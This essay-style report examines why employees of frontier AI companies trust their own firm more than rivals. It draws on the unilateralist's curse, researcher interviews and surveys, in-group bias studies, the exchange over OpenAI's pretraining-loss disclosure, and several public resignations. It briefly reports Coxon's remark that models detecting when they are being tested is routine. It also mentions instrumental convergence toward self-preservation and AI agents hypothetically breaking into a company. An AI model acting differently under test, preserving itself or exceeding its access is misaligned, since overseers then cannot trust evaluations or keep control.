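In the model, the agents make their errors independently. Researchers at frontier AI companies read many of the same papers and often move from one company to another, so they probably make some of the same errors. If all five companies always made the same error, the chance in the original example would fall back to 16%. The real chance is probably somewhere between 16% and the model's figure.

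In the model, the initiative also has the same value whoever undertakes it. Someone who holds the own-company exception rejects this assumption, because she thinks automated AI research would be good at her company and bad at a rival. But she still has to estimate how careful her company is, as people at rivals do for theirs, and the company that most overrates its own care is the most likely to go ahead.

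A slowdown that needs all five companies has the opposite weakness, because the company that thinks least of it can block it by refusing to join, even if the other four are right that it would help. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also arises when any one party can block a plan, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify.

A company that understood the unilateralist's curse would want stronger evidence before acting alone. If nobody else is willing to take a step, the others may have noticed a danger that the company has missed. Bostrom and colleagues model a case where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad and estimates of their value are fairly noisy. An agent on its own could act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

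The agents could also share what they know, hold a vote, or let an institution decide for them while continuing to disagree with it. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They held the Asilomar conference the next year and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

However, the value of a vote depends on who votes. Some people can't undertake an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. Bostrom and colleagues note that leaving these people out could tilt the vote towards going ahead. The same would be true of a vote among frontier AI companies on whether to build superintelligence, since most people who think nobody should build it have not founded a company to do so.

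Deferring to the majority has drawbacks too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done more good than harm in the past, though they reply that people may simply remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. The objection is a good reason not to silence whistleblowers, but a weaker reason to let one company take an irreversible step, because the world can recover from most of the mistakes that mavericks have made so far.

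### Researchers at companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, compared people inside and outside the companies. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked at large technology companies, a start-up and nonprofits.

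The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that could automate AI research, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. Former company researchers had mixed views. Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and most of those who were not very concerned were academics.

The interviewees were split over red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI crosses them. One researcher at a frontier company thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and another thought a fixed limit might block useful progress and look "pretty silly" later. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

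Transparency measures, such as compulsory reporting, were much more popular. Almost everyone favoured them, and five people clearly preferred them to red lines. Company employees have a selfish reason to prefer them, because a reporting rule would cost their employer less than a ban. But one of the five worked at a nonprofit, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of the company researchers themselves said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. More sceptical interviewees thought that companies exaggerate what their AI can do because they depend on investors. Academics face pressures too. One PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A student who takes the idea seriously may therefore keep quiet or go to work for a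 company. Either way, the university will seem more sceptical, so academic opinion is not a neutral baseline for measuring the bias of company staff.

A study this small can show what reasons people give, but not how common their views are. If five of the seven company researchers held some opinion, the true share among all such researchers could be from about 29% to 96%, even if the seven were a random sample, which they were not. Field and colleagues found 10 of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and the rest through papers and workshops on related topics. People with no interest in the question probably declined. The study also groups all the frontier companies together, so it cannot show whether researchers trust their own employer more than its rivals.

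*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a larger survey, which 111 of 1,090 people answered. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, the average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. About 36% of the industry group wanted AGI as soon as possible, compared with 23% of academics.

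This is weak evidence that company staff are less worried than academics, which is the opposite of what the interviews found. The industry group had only 18 members, so two different answers would have removed most of the gap over AGI. The group was also open to anyone who works on AI in industry, and an engineer who builds shopping recommendations may have little in common with one who trains frontier models. Combining them could hide a large difference between frontier AI companies and the rest of the industry.

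Field thinks much of the disagreement comes from unequal knowledge. The least worried people were also the least familiar with safety research. Of everyone surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs with very different goals would still pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Learning about such ideas may make people worry. But people who already worry are also more likely to read about them, and most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a single AI safety fellowship, so the correlation doesn't show whether knowledge causes worry.

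### When a company recruits worried people

Selection can also make a company's staff more worried than other researchers. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and regards AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Amodei's estimate of 20% to 30% was higher than most AI researchers'. Field cites an AI Impacts survey of thousands of them in which about 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

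But an employee can be unusually worried about AI and unusually confident in her employer. Anthropic is likely to hire many people like this, because it attracts those who fear AI and think Anthropic is the best place to do something about it. If one of them puts the risk of extinction at 20%, her estimate is about AI in general. It doesn't show that she would judge her company just as severely, although outsiders may take her frankness as a sign that she would. The own-company exception also requires this combination of fear of AI and trust in one company.

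Self-selection also shapes opinion among Anthropic's critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Safety researchers who trusted Anthropic could work there, while those who distrusted it had good reason not to. Neither Adler's acquaintances nor Anthropic's staff are therefore a random sample of safety researchers.

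A growing company may also run short of recruits who share its founders' worries. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A company that needs thousands of engineers, salespeople and accountants cannot find them all among people who have spent years thinking about AI risk. If the newcomers worry less, the average level of worry will fall even though the founders are as worried as ever.

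Employees may also differ from academics because they have learned something at work. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that insiders had watched AI improve for years and had seen arguments that it would stall, which "just turned out to be false". Later events support the insiders on this point, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code less than a year after the interviews. The people who saw a clear path towards automating research were right about at least the coding part, whether they learned it at work or already believed it when they joined.

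Researchers could separate learning from selection by questioning recruits before they start work and again a year later, including those who have left. If individuals had changed their minds, the cause would probably be experience or their colleagues' influence, whereas a change in the company's average without any change in individual opinions would be due to selection. The four former company researchers in the interviews had the same kind of inside experience as the seven current ones, yet their views on the path to automated research were more mixed. Doubters may have been more likely to leave, or people may have begun to doubt after leaving, but interviewing four people once isn't enough to tell which.

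## Why do employees trust their own colleagues and doubt rivals' motives?

An employee of a frontier AI company sees how her colleagues behave when a test goes badly, and which of them will argue with a manager. She knows a rival's staff mostly through their announcements and what her own colleagues say about them, so it makes sense for her to be surer of her colleagues. But she may also show in-group trust, meaning she trusts members of her own group more than outsiders on the same evidence.

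Shaya Zarkesh thinks something like this happened to him at Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and resigned less than two years later. In late November 2026 he published an open letter to his former colleagues.

### Why good news about a rival can be unwelcome

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, begins with the belief, which he still considers sincere, that AI will be safer if the people building it understand its risks and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Someone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can use it to excuse safety compromises that help it stay there. But this defence of Anthropic's speed works only if the competitors would be worse leaders. The better Anthropic's staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify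 their own acceleration on safety grounds. Zarkesh worries that this gives people at the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, and of Sam Altman in particular.

If he is right, a sincere safety measure at OpenAI is awkward news for people at Anthropic. Someone who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe should find it very good news, because it makes the world safer if OpenAI leads and gives Anthropic less reason to race. It is unwelcome only to someone who also wants to believe that the racing so far was justified.

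Zarkesh says he was such a person. He was proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling to think it might have made the world worse. He describes a position in which "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He did not see how much motivated reasoning he was doing until he had left, partly because the clever, well-meaning people around him shared his biases. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, adds that he used to call the company's culture a "hive mind" without realising what harm its distrust of other companies might do.

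He thinks this reasoning explains why Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and now it sees progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He believes Anthropic has sped up the race considerably, and that its hostility towards competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

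In his letter, Zarkesh is confident that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world and that Anthropic selects for altruistic people, and he doesn't attack anyone's sincerity. He credits the company with useful alignment research, work on regulation and real sacrifices, including letting in outside evaluators, delaying a training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

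This is one person's account, and Zarkesh may have replaced one bias with another. People who resign from a good job usually want to believe they were right to leave. He spent the next three months talking to employees of other companies, AI safety researchers and journalists, and became more convinced, but many of those people probably already had doubts about Anthropic. His admission that he had fooled himself is still more credible than an accusation that his colleagues had fooled themselves, because it is embarrassing and he had direct evidence for it.

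### Favouring a group that barely exists

In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues looked for the minimum conditions under which people favour their own group. They asked 64 schoolboys in Bristol to guess how many dots had flashed on a screen, then told each boy that he was an overestimator or an underestimator, though they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided points, worth a little money, between two others whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not give any to himself. When only one of the two belonged to his own group, most boys gave that one more.

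In a second experiment, researchers divided 48 boys by their supposed taste in paintings and tested whether they preferred more points for their own group or a bigger lead over the other group. One set of options ran from 7 points for a member of their own group and 1 for an outsider, up to 19 for their own and 25 for the outsider, which was best for both recipients. The boys' choices leaned towards the first option, so they were giving up points for their own group to keep it ahead.

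Handing out pennies, as the boys did, is very different from judging whether a rival's safety plan is sincere. Later work measured cooperation, which is closer. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined many such experiments in 2014 and found that people cooperated more with their own group by about a third of a standard deviation. This means the average person dealing with an insider cooperates more than about 63% of people dealing with an outsider. The effect was larger when people's results depended on each other, and it came more from favouring insiders than from hostility to outsiders. So an Anthropic employee could end up with a lopsided view of her company and OpenAI just by being a little too generous to her own colleagues, even if she doesn't dislike OpenAI's staff.

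In a 2009 study by Margaret Foddy, Michael Platow and Toshio Yamagishi, students chose whether a member of their own group or of another group would decide how much money they received. They tended to choose their own group, even when they held a worse stereotype of it than of the other group. The preference faded when they learned that the person deciding would not know which group they belonged to. They seem to have expected members of their own group to favour them, without thinking those members more honest in general. An employee may be right to expect her colleagues to treat her well, but that is poor evidence of how her company will treat the rest of the world.

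People also explain the same behaviour differently depending on who does it. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges asked American Democrats and Republicans, Israelis and Palestinians why each side took part in their conflict. Respondents mostly thought their own side acted out of love for its members and the other side out of hatred. Offering Americans money for an accurate judgment of the other party reduced the gap, which suggests that they could have judged better but had not been trying to. Employees of an AI company might similarly believe that they are racing to keep the technology safe while their rivals are racing for money and power.

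### OpenAI's disclosure

Zarkesh's own test case is something OpenAI did on 22 November, four days before he first published the letter. It released the pretraining losses of its models, which companies normally guard closely. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast amount of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts:

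loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

where n is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

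Jakub Pachocki wants companies to use such figures to pace themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he concedes that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety measures are more urgent. He proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

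A limit on how far pretraining loss can fall could soon hold OpenAI back. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Zarkesh called OpenAI's disclosure "a true olive branch" because the company had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Amodei's essay of 30 November ran to 4,033 words, by the count in 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), and gave the disclosure one approving sentence. Zarkesh found this dismissive.

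Anthropic gave a fuller answer on 4 December, when its chief science officer and co-founder, Kaplan (2026), called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He also explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. Anthropic neither ignored the offer nor explained it away, though a reader of the letter might have predicted one or the other. Kaplan's post came out three days after the letter's last update, so the criticism may have helped prompt it, or Anthropic may already have been preparing the figures.

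OpenAI was just as reserved about Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators and delay its next training run. Altman had welcomed Amodei's September plan, but The Rupture Brief found no mention of outside checks in Pachocki's essay or in one that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November. The omission does not show that OpenAI objects to outside checks. Altman and Brockman did write that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Each company described its own sacrifice at greater length than the other's.

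### When an offer loses value because an opponent made it

Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger used the term "reactive devaluation" for an obstacle to agreement in which people think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In a 1980s study, they and their colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the plan was attributed to President Reagan, 90% thought it would favour the United States or treat both sides evenly. The figure was 80% when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when it was attributed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

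Some of that drop is reasonable, because Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something bad for the Soviet Union. But a deal can benefit both sides, and both would have gained from a lower chance of nuclear war.

Another of their studies compared two offers from the same opponent, and people valued each offer less when the opponent was about to make it. Students at Stanford were campaigning for the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. They compared two compromises: the university could immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African army or police, or it could promise to sell everything in two years if apartheid had not ended. When neither plan was imminent, 69% thought the immediate sale was the bigger concession. That fell to 40% among students who read that the university was about to adopt it, and rose to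 85% among those who read that the university was about to adopt the two-year plan instead.

In Anthropic's response to OpenAI, Kaplan's technical objections are hard to attribute to rivalry, because outsiders had already raised most of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for the data but noted that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. That later training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which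 "may be a more dangerous path", and this warning would be just as relevant if another company had proposed the limit.

Reactive devaluation would be easier to see in first impressions than in a considered reply, since a motivated critic could find real faults in almost any proposal. Zarkesh makes this point himself, and doubts that even Anthropic could separate its good arguments from its competitive interests. To test for reactive devaluation, researchers could show employees of each company the same plan for pacing, with the author's name chosen at random, and ask how much it would help prevent a catastrophe. If Anthropic's staff rated it much lower with Pachocki's name on it than with Kaplan's, the plan's faults could not explain the difference.

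### Whom would each plan favour?

Davidmanheim noticed that a careless version of OpenAI's limit would work against Anthropic, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −120 for each. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens has a loss of 120 ÷ 130, or 0.92, while one that splits it into 170 tokens has a loss of 120 ÷ 170, or 0.71. The second model seems to have almost reached a limit of 0.70, although it is no better than the first.

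Measuring the loss per character would avoid this. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Davidmanheim wrote back that people acting in good faith do not leave the other side to explain why a rule needs changing to be fair. That criticism seems harsh, since Pachocki had written "perplexity and other measurements" and was asking for a discussion. It also shows how readily people suspect a company's motives on behalf of its rival, since Davidmanheim was not writing for Anthropic.

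Anthropic's preferences suit Anthropic too. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that held every company to the same rate of progress would tend to keep Anthropic in front. A requirement to admit evaluators would also be a smaller change for a company that already has them. The training delay is harder to explain as disguised self-interest, because it disadvantages only Anthropic, though the company may gain in reputation.

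None of this makes either plan bad. Companies rarely propose rules that would ruin them, so any rule they offer will probably suit them. Zarkesh accepts that OpenAI may expect a limit based on loss to help it competitively, but still thinks the company made the offer in good faith. Each rule should be judged by how much it would lower the danger and whether the companies can correct the parts that favor one of them. One such correction is to count characters instead of tokens, which OpenAI's staff quickly accepted.

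### Companies founded on distrust

Anthropic was already suspicious of OpenAI when most of its current staff joined, and OpenAI began with a similar suspicion of Google. In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop AI development, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

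The founders soon turned the same argument on each other. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control a planned for-profit company, OpenAI's research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman. He agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said OpenAI should therefore not adopt a structure that would let Musk create one either. Musk left the board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. By then Amodei and his co-founders had left OpenAI over its approach to safety and started Anthropic. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

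Each of these decisions could be sensible on its own. OpenAI's founders had no way to control Google, and Anthropic's had failed to change OpenAI from within. But every split added another competitor. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the two companies' rivalry. People who leave because they cannot trust a leader with powerful AI may therefore make it arrive sooner, and give that leader a reason to distrust them.

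Anthropic's founders formed their opinion of OpenAI by working there. Most of Anthropic's present staff never worked there and got their opinion from the founders or from OpenAI's reputation. A conflict that ended in 2020 gives them less evidence about OpenAI's present staff than it gave the founders about their colleagues at the time. They may be right, but if they simply share the founders' view, they have less evidence than their confidence suggests. And if several thousand people repeat the same judgment to each other, they can come to feel that each of them reached it independently.

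### Can responsible people make up an irresponsible company?

An employee who trusts her colleagues often extends that trust to the people who run the company. She may reason that nobody she works with would take a reckless risk, so the company will not take one either. But the company could still take one even if she is right about everyone.

Suppose three executives must decide whether to release a model. Each would release it only if the tests are adequate, the safeguards work and the company could detect misbehaviour in time. They disagree about which of these conditions has failed.

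| | Adequate tests? | Working safeguards? | Timely detection? | Would release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executive B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Executive C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company settles each condition by majority and then applies its rule, it will release a model that every executive thinks it should hold back. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that no simple change to the voting on each question removes this kind of problem in general. Large companies are particularly exposed because separate teams sign off on testing, safeguards and monitoring. They can protect themselves by asking the people involved, as a final step, whether the model should be released, all things considered.

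Good people also behave differently under time pressure. In a 1973 study, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at a theological seminary, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Whether their talk was about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. The sample was small, but the result suggests that colleagues who care deeply about safety, and have been careful when they had time, may be less careful when they expect a rival to release its next model within weeks.

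Employees also rely on managers to explain decisions that look bad from outside. Suppose Anthropic's leaders drop a commitment and give the staff a convincing reason. How much this should reassure an employee depends on how likely she would be to hear a convincing reason if the decision were wrong. Clever leaders who believed in the decision would probably still have one. If she would hear one 95% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong, it should raise her odds that they are right by a factor of only 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. Five such explanations should raise them by a factor of about 2.4. If she doubled her odds each time, she would raise them by a factor of 32. She would then be far more confident in the leadership than the explanations justify, even though nobody had lied to her.

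Anthropic's leaders are more likely to be well-meaning but mistaken, or to drift through a series of choices that each seemed a small step from the last, than to plot to deceive their staff. The company employs people who left OpenAI over this sort of concern, and they would be hard to fool for long. The leaders' sincerity reassures employees that they aren't being deceived, but not that the leaders are right, and it may make a leader more persuasive when she is wrong.

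Still, who works at a company affects what it does. A conscientious engineer is more likely to report an alarming result, and a manager who expects her staff to object will think harder before overruling a safety team. A company almost certainly needs responsible employees to act responsibly, though having them doesn't guarantee it.

### What colleagues and a rival's record can show

Distrust of a rival can be well founded. Zarkesh himself, as quoted by IT之家, says he understands that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust its competitors, especially OpenAI. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. An employee is right to give OpenAI's next promise less weight because of this.

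She should read her own company's record the same way. Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. The two cases differ, and she may have good reasons for judging one more harshly. But if she explains OpenAI's broken promise by its character and Anthropic's by its circumstances, she should check whether she knows anything about OpenAI's circumstances at the time.

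An employee's knowledge of her colleagues is real evidence, and an outsider who dismisses it as tribal loyalty ignores useful information. It is strongest on questions close to her work, such as whether her team reports its test results honestly. It is weaker on what the chief executive would do if a competitor were a month ahead, because she has probably never seen him in that situation and his decision may depend more on the competitor than on him.

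Actions that cost a company money are firmer grounds for trust, because a careless company has less reason to take them. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed several such decisions, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to the model Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps came at substantial cost, and relays Amodei's remark that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. A critic could also suggest one for OpenAI's decision to publish its losses. An Anthropic employee who thinks such suspicion is unfair to Amodei has the same reason to think it is unfair to Pachocki.

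Zarkesh advises his former colleagues to meet people from other companies. Research on contact between groups gives this some support. In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies of such contact and found that people with more of it tended to be less prejudiced, with an average correlation of −0.21. The correlation is modest, and part of it may arise because less prejudiced people seek more contact. Most of the studies concerned ethnic and other social groups, whose members were not competing to build the same product. Meeting OpenAI's staff might confirm an Anthropic researcher's doubts, but her opinion of them would then depend on what she had seen herself, as her opinion of her own colleagues already does.

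## What do people who resigned say about their former employers?

Zarkesh is one of the few people who have left a frontier AI company and then publicly criticized it. They know how the company works and no longer depend on it for a salary. They are also unusual, since most of their colleagues stayed.

The best-known early cases came from OpenAI. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left the same spring and was willing to lose his vested shares rather than sign an exit agreement. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for it, and that colleagues who tried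 to publish research on the risks felt a "chilling effect". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher, but pretraining research aims to make models more capable. Coxon was therefore objecting to his own work, unlike Leike, who had complained that OpenAI neglected his team's work.

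Coxon announced his decision in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He said that executives admit their fear in private but use milder words with the press. Another post, quoted in paddo's (2026) blog article *I Agree With Jacob*, is only about Anthropic. Coxon wrote that people there understand the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly", so they think they must get there first despite the risk. This is close to a definition of the own-company exception. Coxon had just been working among people he thinks hold this view, but he does not say how many of them do.

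Coxon lost all his Anthropic equity when he left. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had been there for four months and that, according to Coxon, employees must stay for six months before any shares vest. The usual wait is a year. If the six-month rule applies to everyone, the typical Anthropic employee, who has been there for about nine months, has already passed the first vesting date, and fewer employees are still waiting for theirs than would be under the usual schedule.

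If Coxon's grant vested evenly over four years, two more months would have given him an eighth of it. The company listed in November, shortly after that point, so anyone timing an exit for profit would have waited. His dates are in some doubt, because paddo cites one report that he joined only in July and critics who say he stayed six weeks. If either is right, he was further from vesting and had also seen less of the company.

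"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Mills. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and a scandal at Anthropic might raise their value. But he accused both companies in the same sentence. Anyone who believes him should think less of OpenAI too, so the half of his charge that concerns OpenAI goes against his own financial interest.

In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This can be reconciled with his claim that "neither company is acting responsibly" if he means that the race itself is irresponsible. A company can follow all its own procedures and still build something it does not know how to control. On this reading, Coxon mostly accepts Anthropic's reputation for care but denies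 that being careful entitles it to race.

Coxon's account of Anthropic's conduct so far deserves more weight than his prediction that racing companies will cut corners. He was describing what he saw, although a pretraining researcher with four months at the company may not see how it decides on a launch. The account also weakens his own case, and someone with a grudge would probably have left it out. The prediction is an argument that an outsider could make equally well.

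He did tell Mills that models' ability to detect when they are being tested is now "just a daily fact" of the work. He also thought that "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped to justify pressing on. Zarkesh, who worked on a different team, made much the same complaint eleven weeks later, though he had presumably read Coxon's interviews by then.

### What did Amodei agree with?

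Anthropic responded with a statement to CBS that mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Three Anthropic researchers were franker. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleagues Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

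paddo thinks this description of their differences is misleading, and that Amodei agreed with the diagnosis while prescribing the opposite treatment. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Amodei's essay of the day before had ruled out "halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also thought that the last stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", while Amodei's first step had Anthropic set its own pace with outside evaluators watching.

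Amodei and Coxon disagree about whether a ban should be an option at all, which Amodei's friendly summary makes easy to miss, but their views are not opposites. Amodei also wanted to slow down, and PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His later steps involve other companies and governments, so he does not want Anthropic to decide everything alone. Coxon said only that a ban might be necessary.

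Coxon claimed that the people building AI think it could kill everyone, and accused their companies of behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger explicitly endorsed the claim about danger, but responded to the accusation by saying that Anthropic was trying its best. An employee can agree with nearly everything Coxon says about AI and still think Anthropic is right to build it.

The endorsements are nonetheless valuable evidence, because they came from people who still worked for Anthropic and had a strong incentive to play down the danger. paddo attributes the reach of Coxon's first post to the endorsements. The post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024. That explanation is a guess, and a coordinated launch probably helped too, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared, though planned publicity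 does not make the posts less accurate.

### David Robinson

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, had seen many more of its decisions. He led transparency work on the safety team and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his resignation on 3 October 2026 in an essay for The Atlantic, in which he wrote that the company's culture was broken. After three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees", a phrase that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) repeats from TechCrunch. On the usual schedule, seven-eighths of his first equity grant would already have vested, so he probably gave up a smaller share of his grant than Coxon did.

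Robinson objects to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, watching for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Robinson calls this trial and error, and argues that it "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as the models become more powerful.

Suppose each launch carries a 5% chance of a serious failure that nobody foresaw. The chance of at least one in 12 launches is then 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. That may be tolerable when a failure means an embarrassing chatbot, but much less so when it means agents breaking into another company. Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, which plan slowly and use layers of backup so that a single mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). In the example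 above, a backup that caught nine out of ten of the failures would cut the 46% to about 6%, as long as it did not tend to fail for the same reasons as the first safeguard.

He does not blame his former colleagues, who "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He thinks the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and leaves too little time for care. His job was to document the results, and his account fits the argument that responsible people can make up an irresponsible company.

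OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is awkward for its critics, because a company whose culture was broken in every respect would probably have released the model. But Robinson's complaint was about the habits of several years, and we can learn little from one cancelled launch about how often OpenAI should have cancelled others.

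### Ivan Vendrov on fear and greed

Vendrov was recruited to Anthropic in 2022, in good part because one co-founder seemed influential. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), he writes that a "fear-greed complex" paralysed him there three years before the essay, and that he now finds it all over the San Francisco Bay Area. He links it to rumours of huge funding rounds and gossip about who is close to whom. The combination could well be hard to think through, because fear of what a rival might build and greed for what one's own company might gain can both make people want to go faster, and someone who feels both cannot easily tell which one persuaded them.

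His larger claim is that Anthropic tries to gain power, but only in ways that let it look like "the good guys". He thinks its staff want to look good to themselves, to each other and to history, and that the company makes serious sacrifices for this. He does not think they are pretending, and he believes many of them sincerely pursue the good. But he thinks an organisation of thousands cannot coordinate around anything as complicated as the actual good, so it coordinates around a slogan instead.

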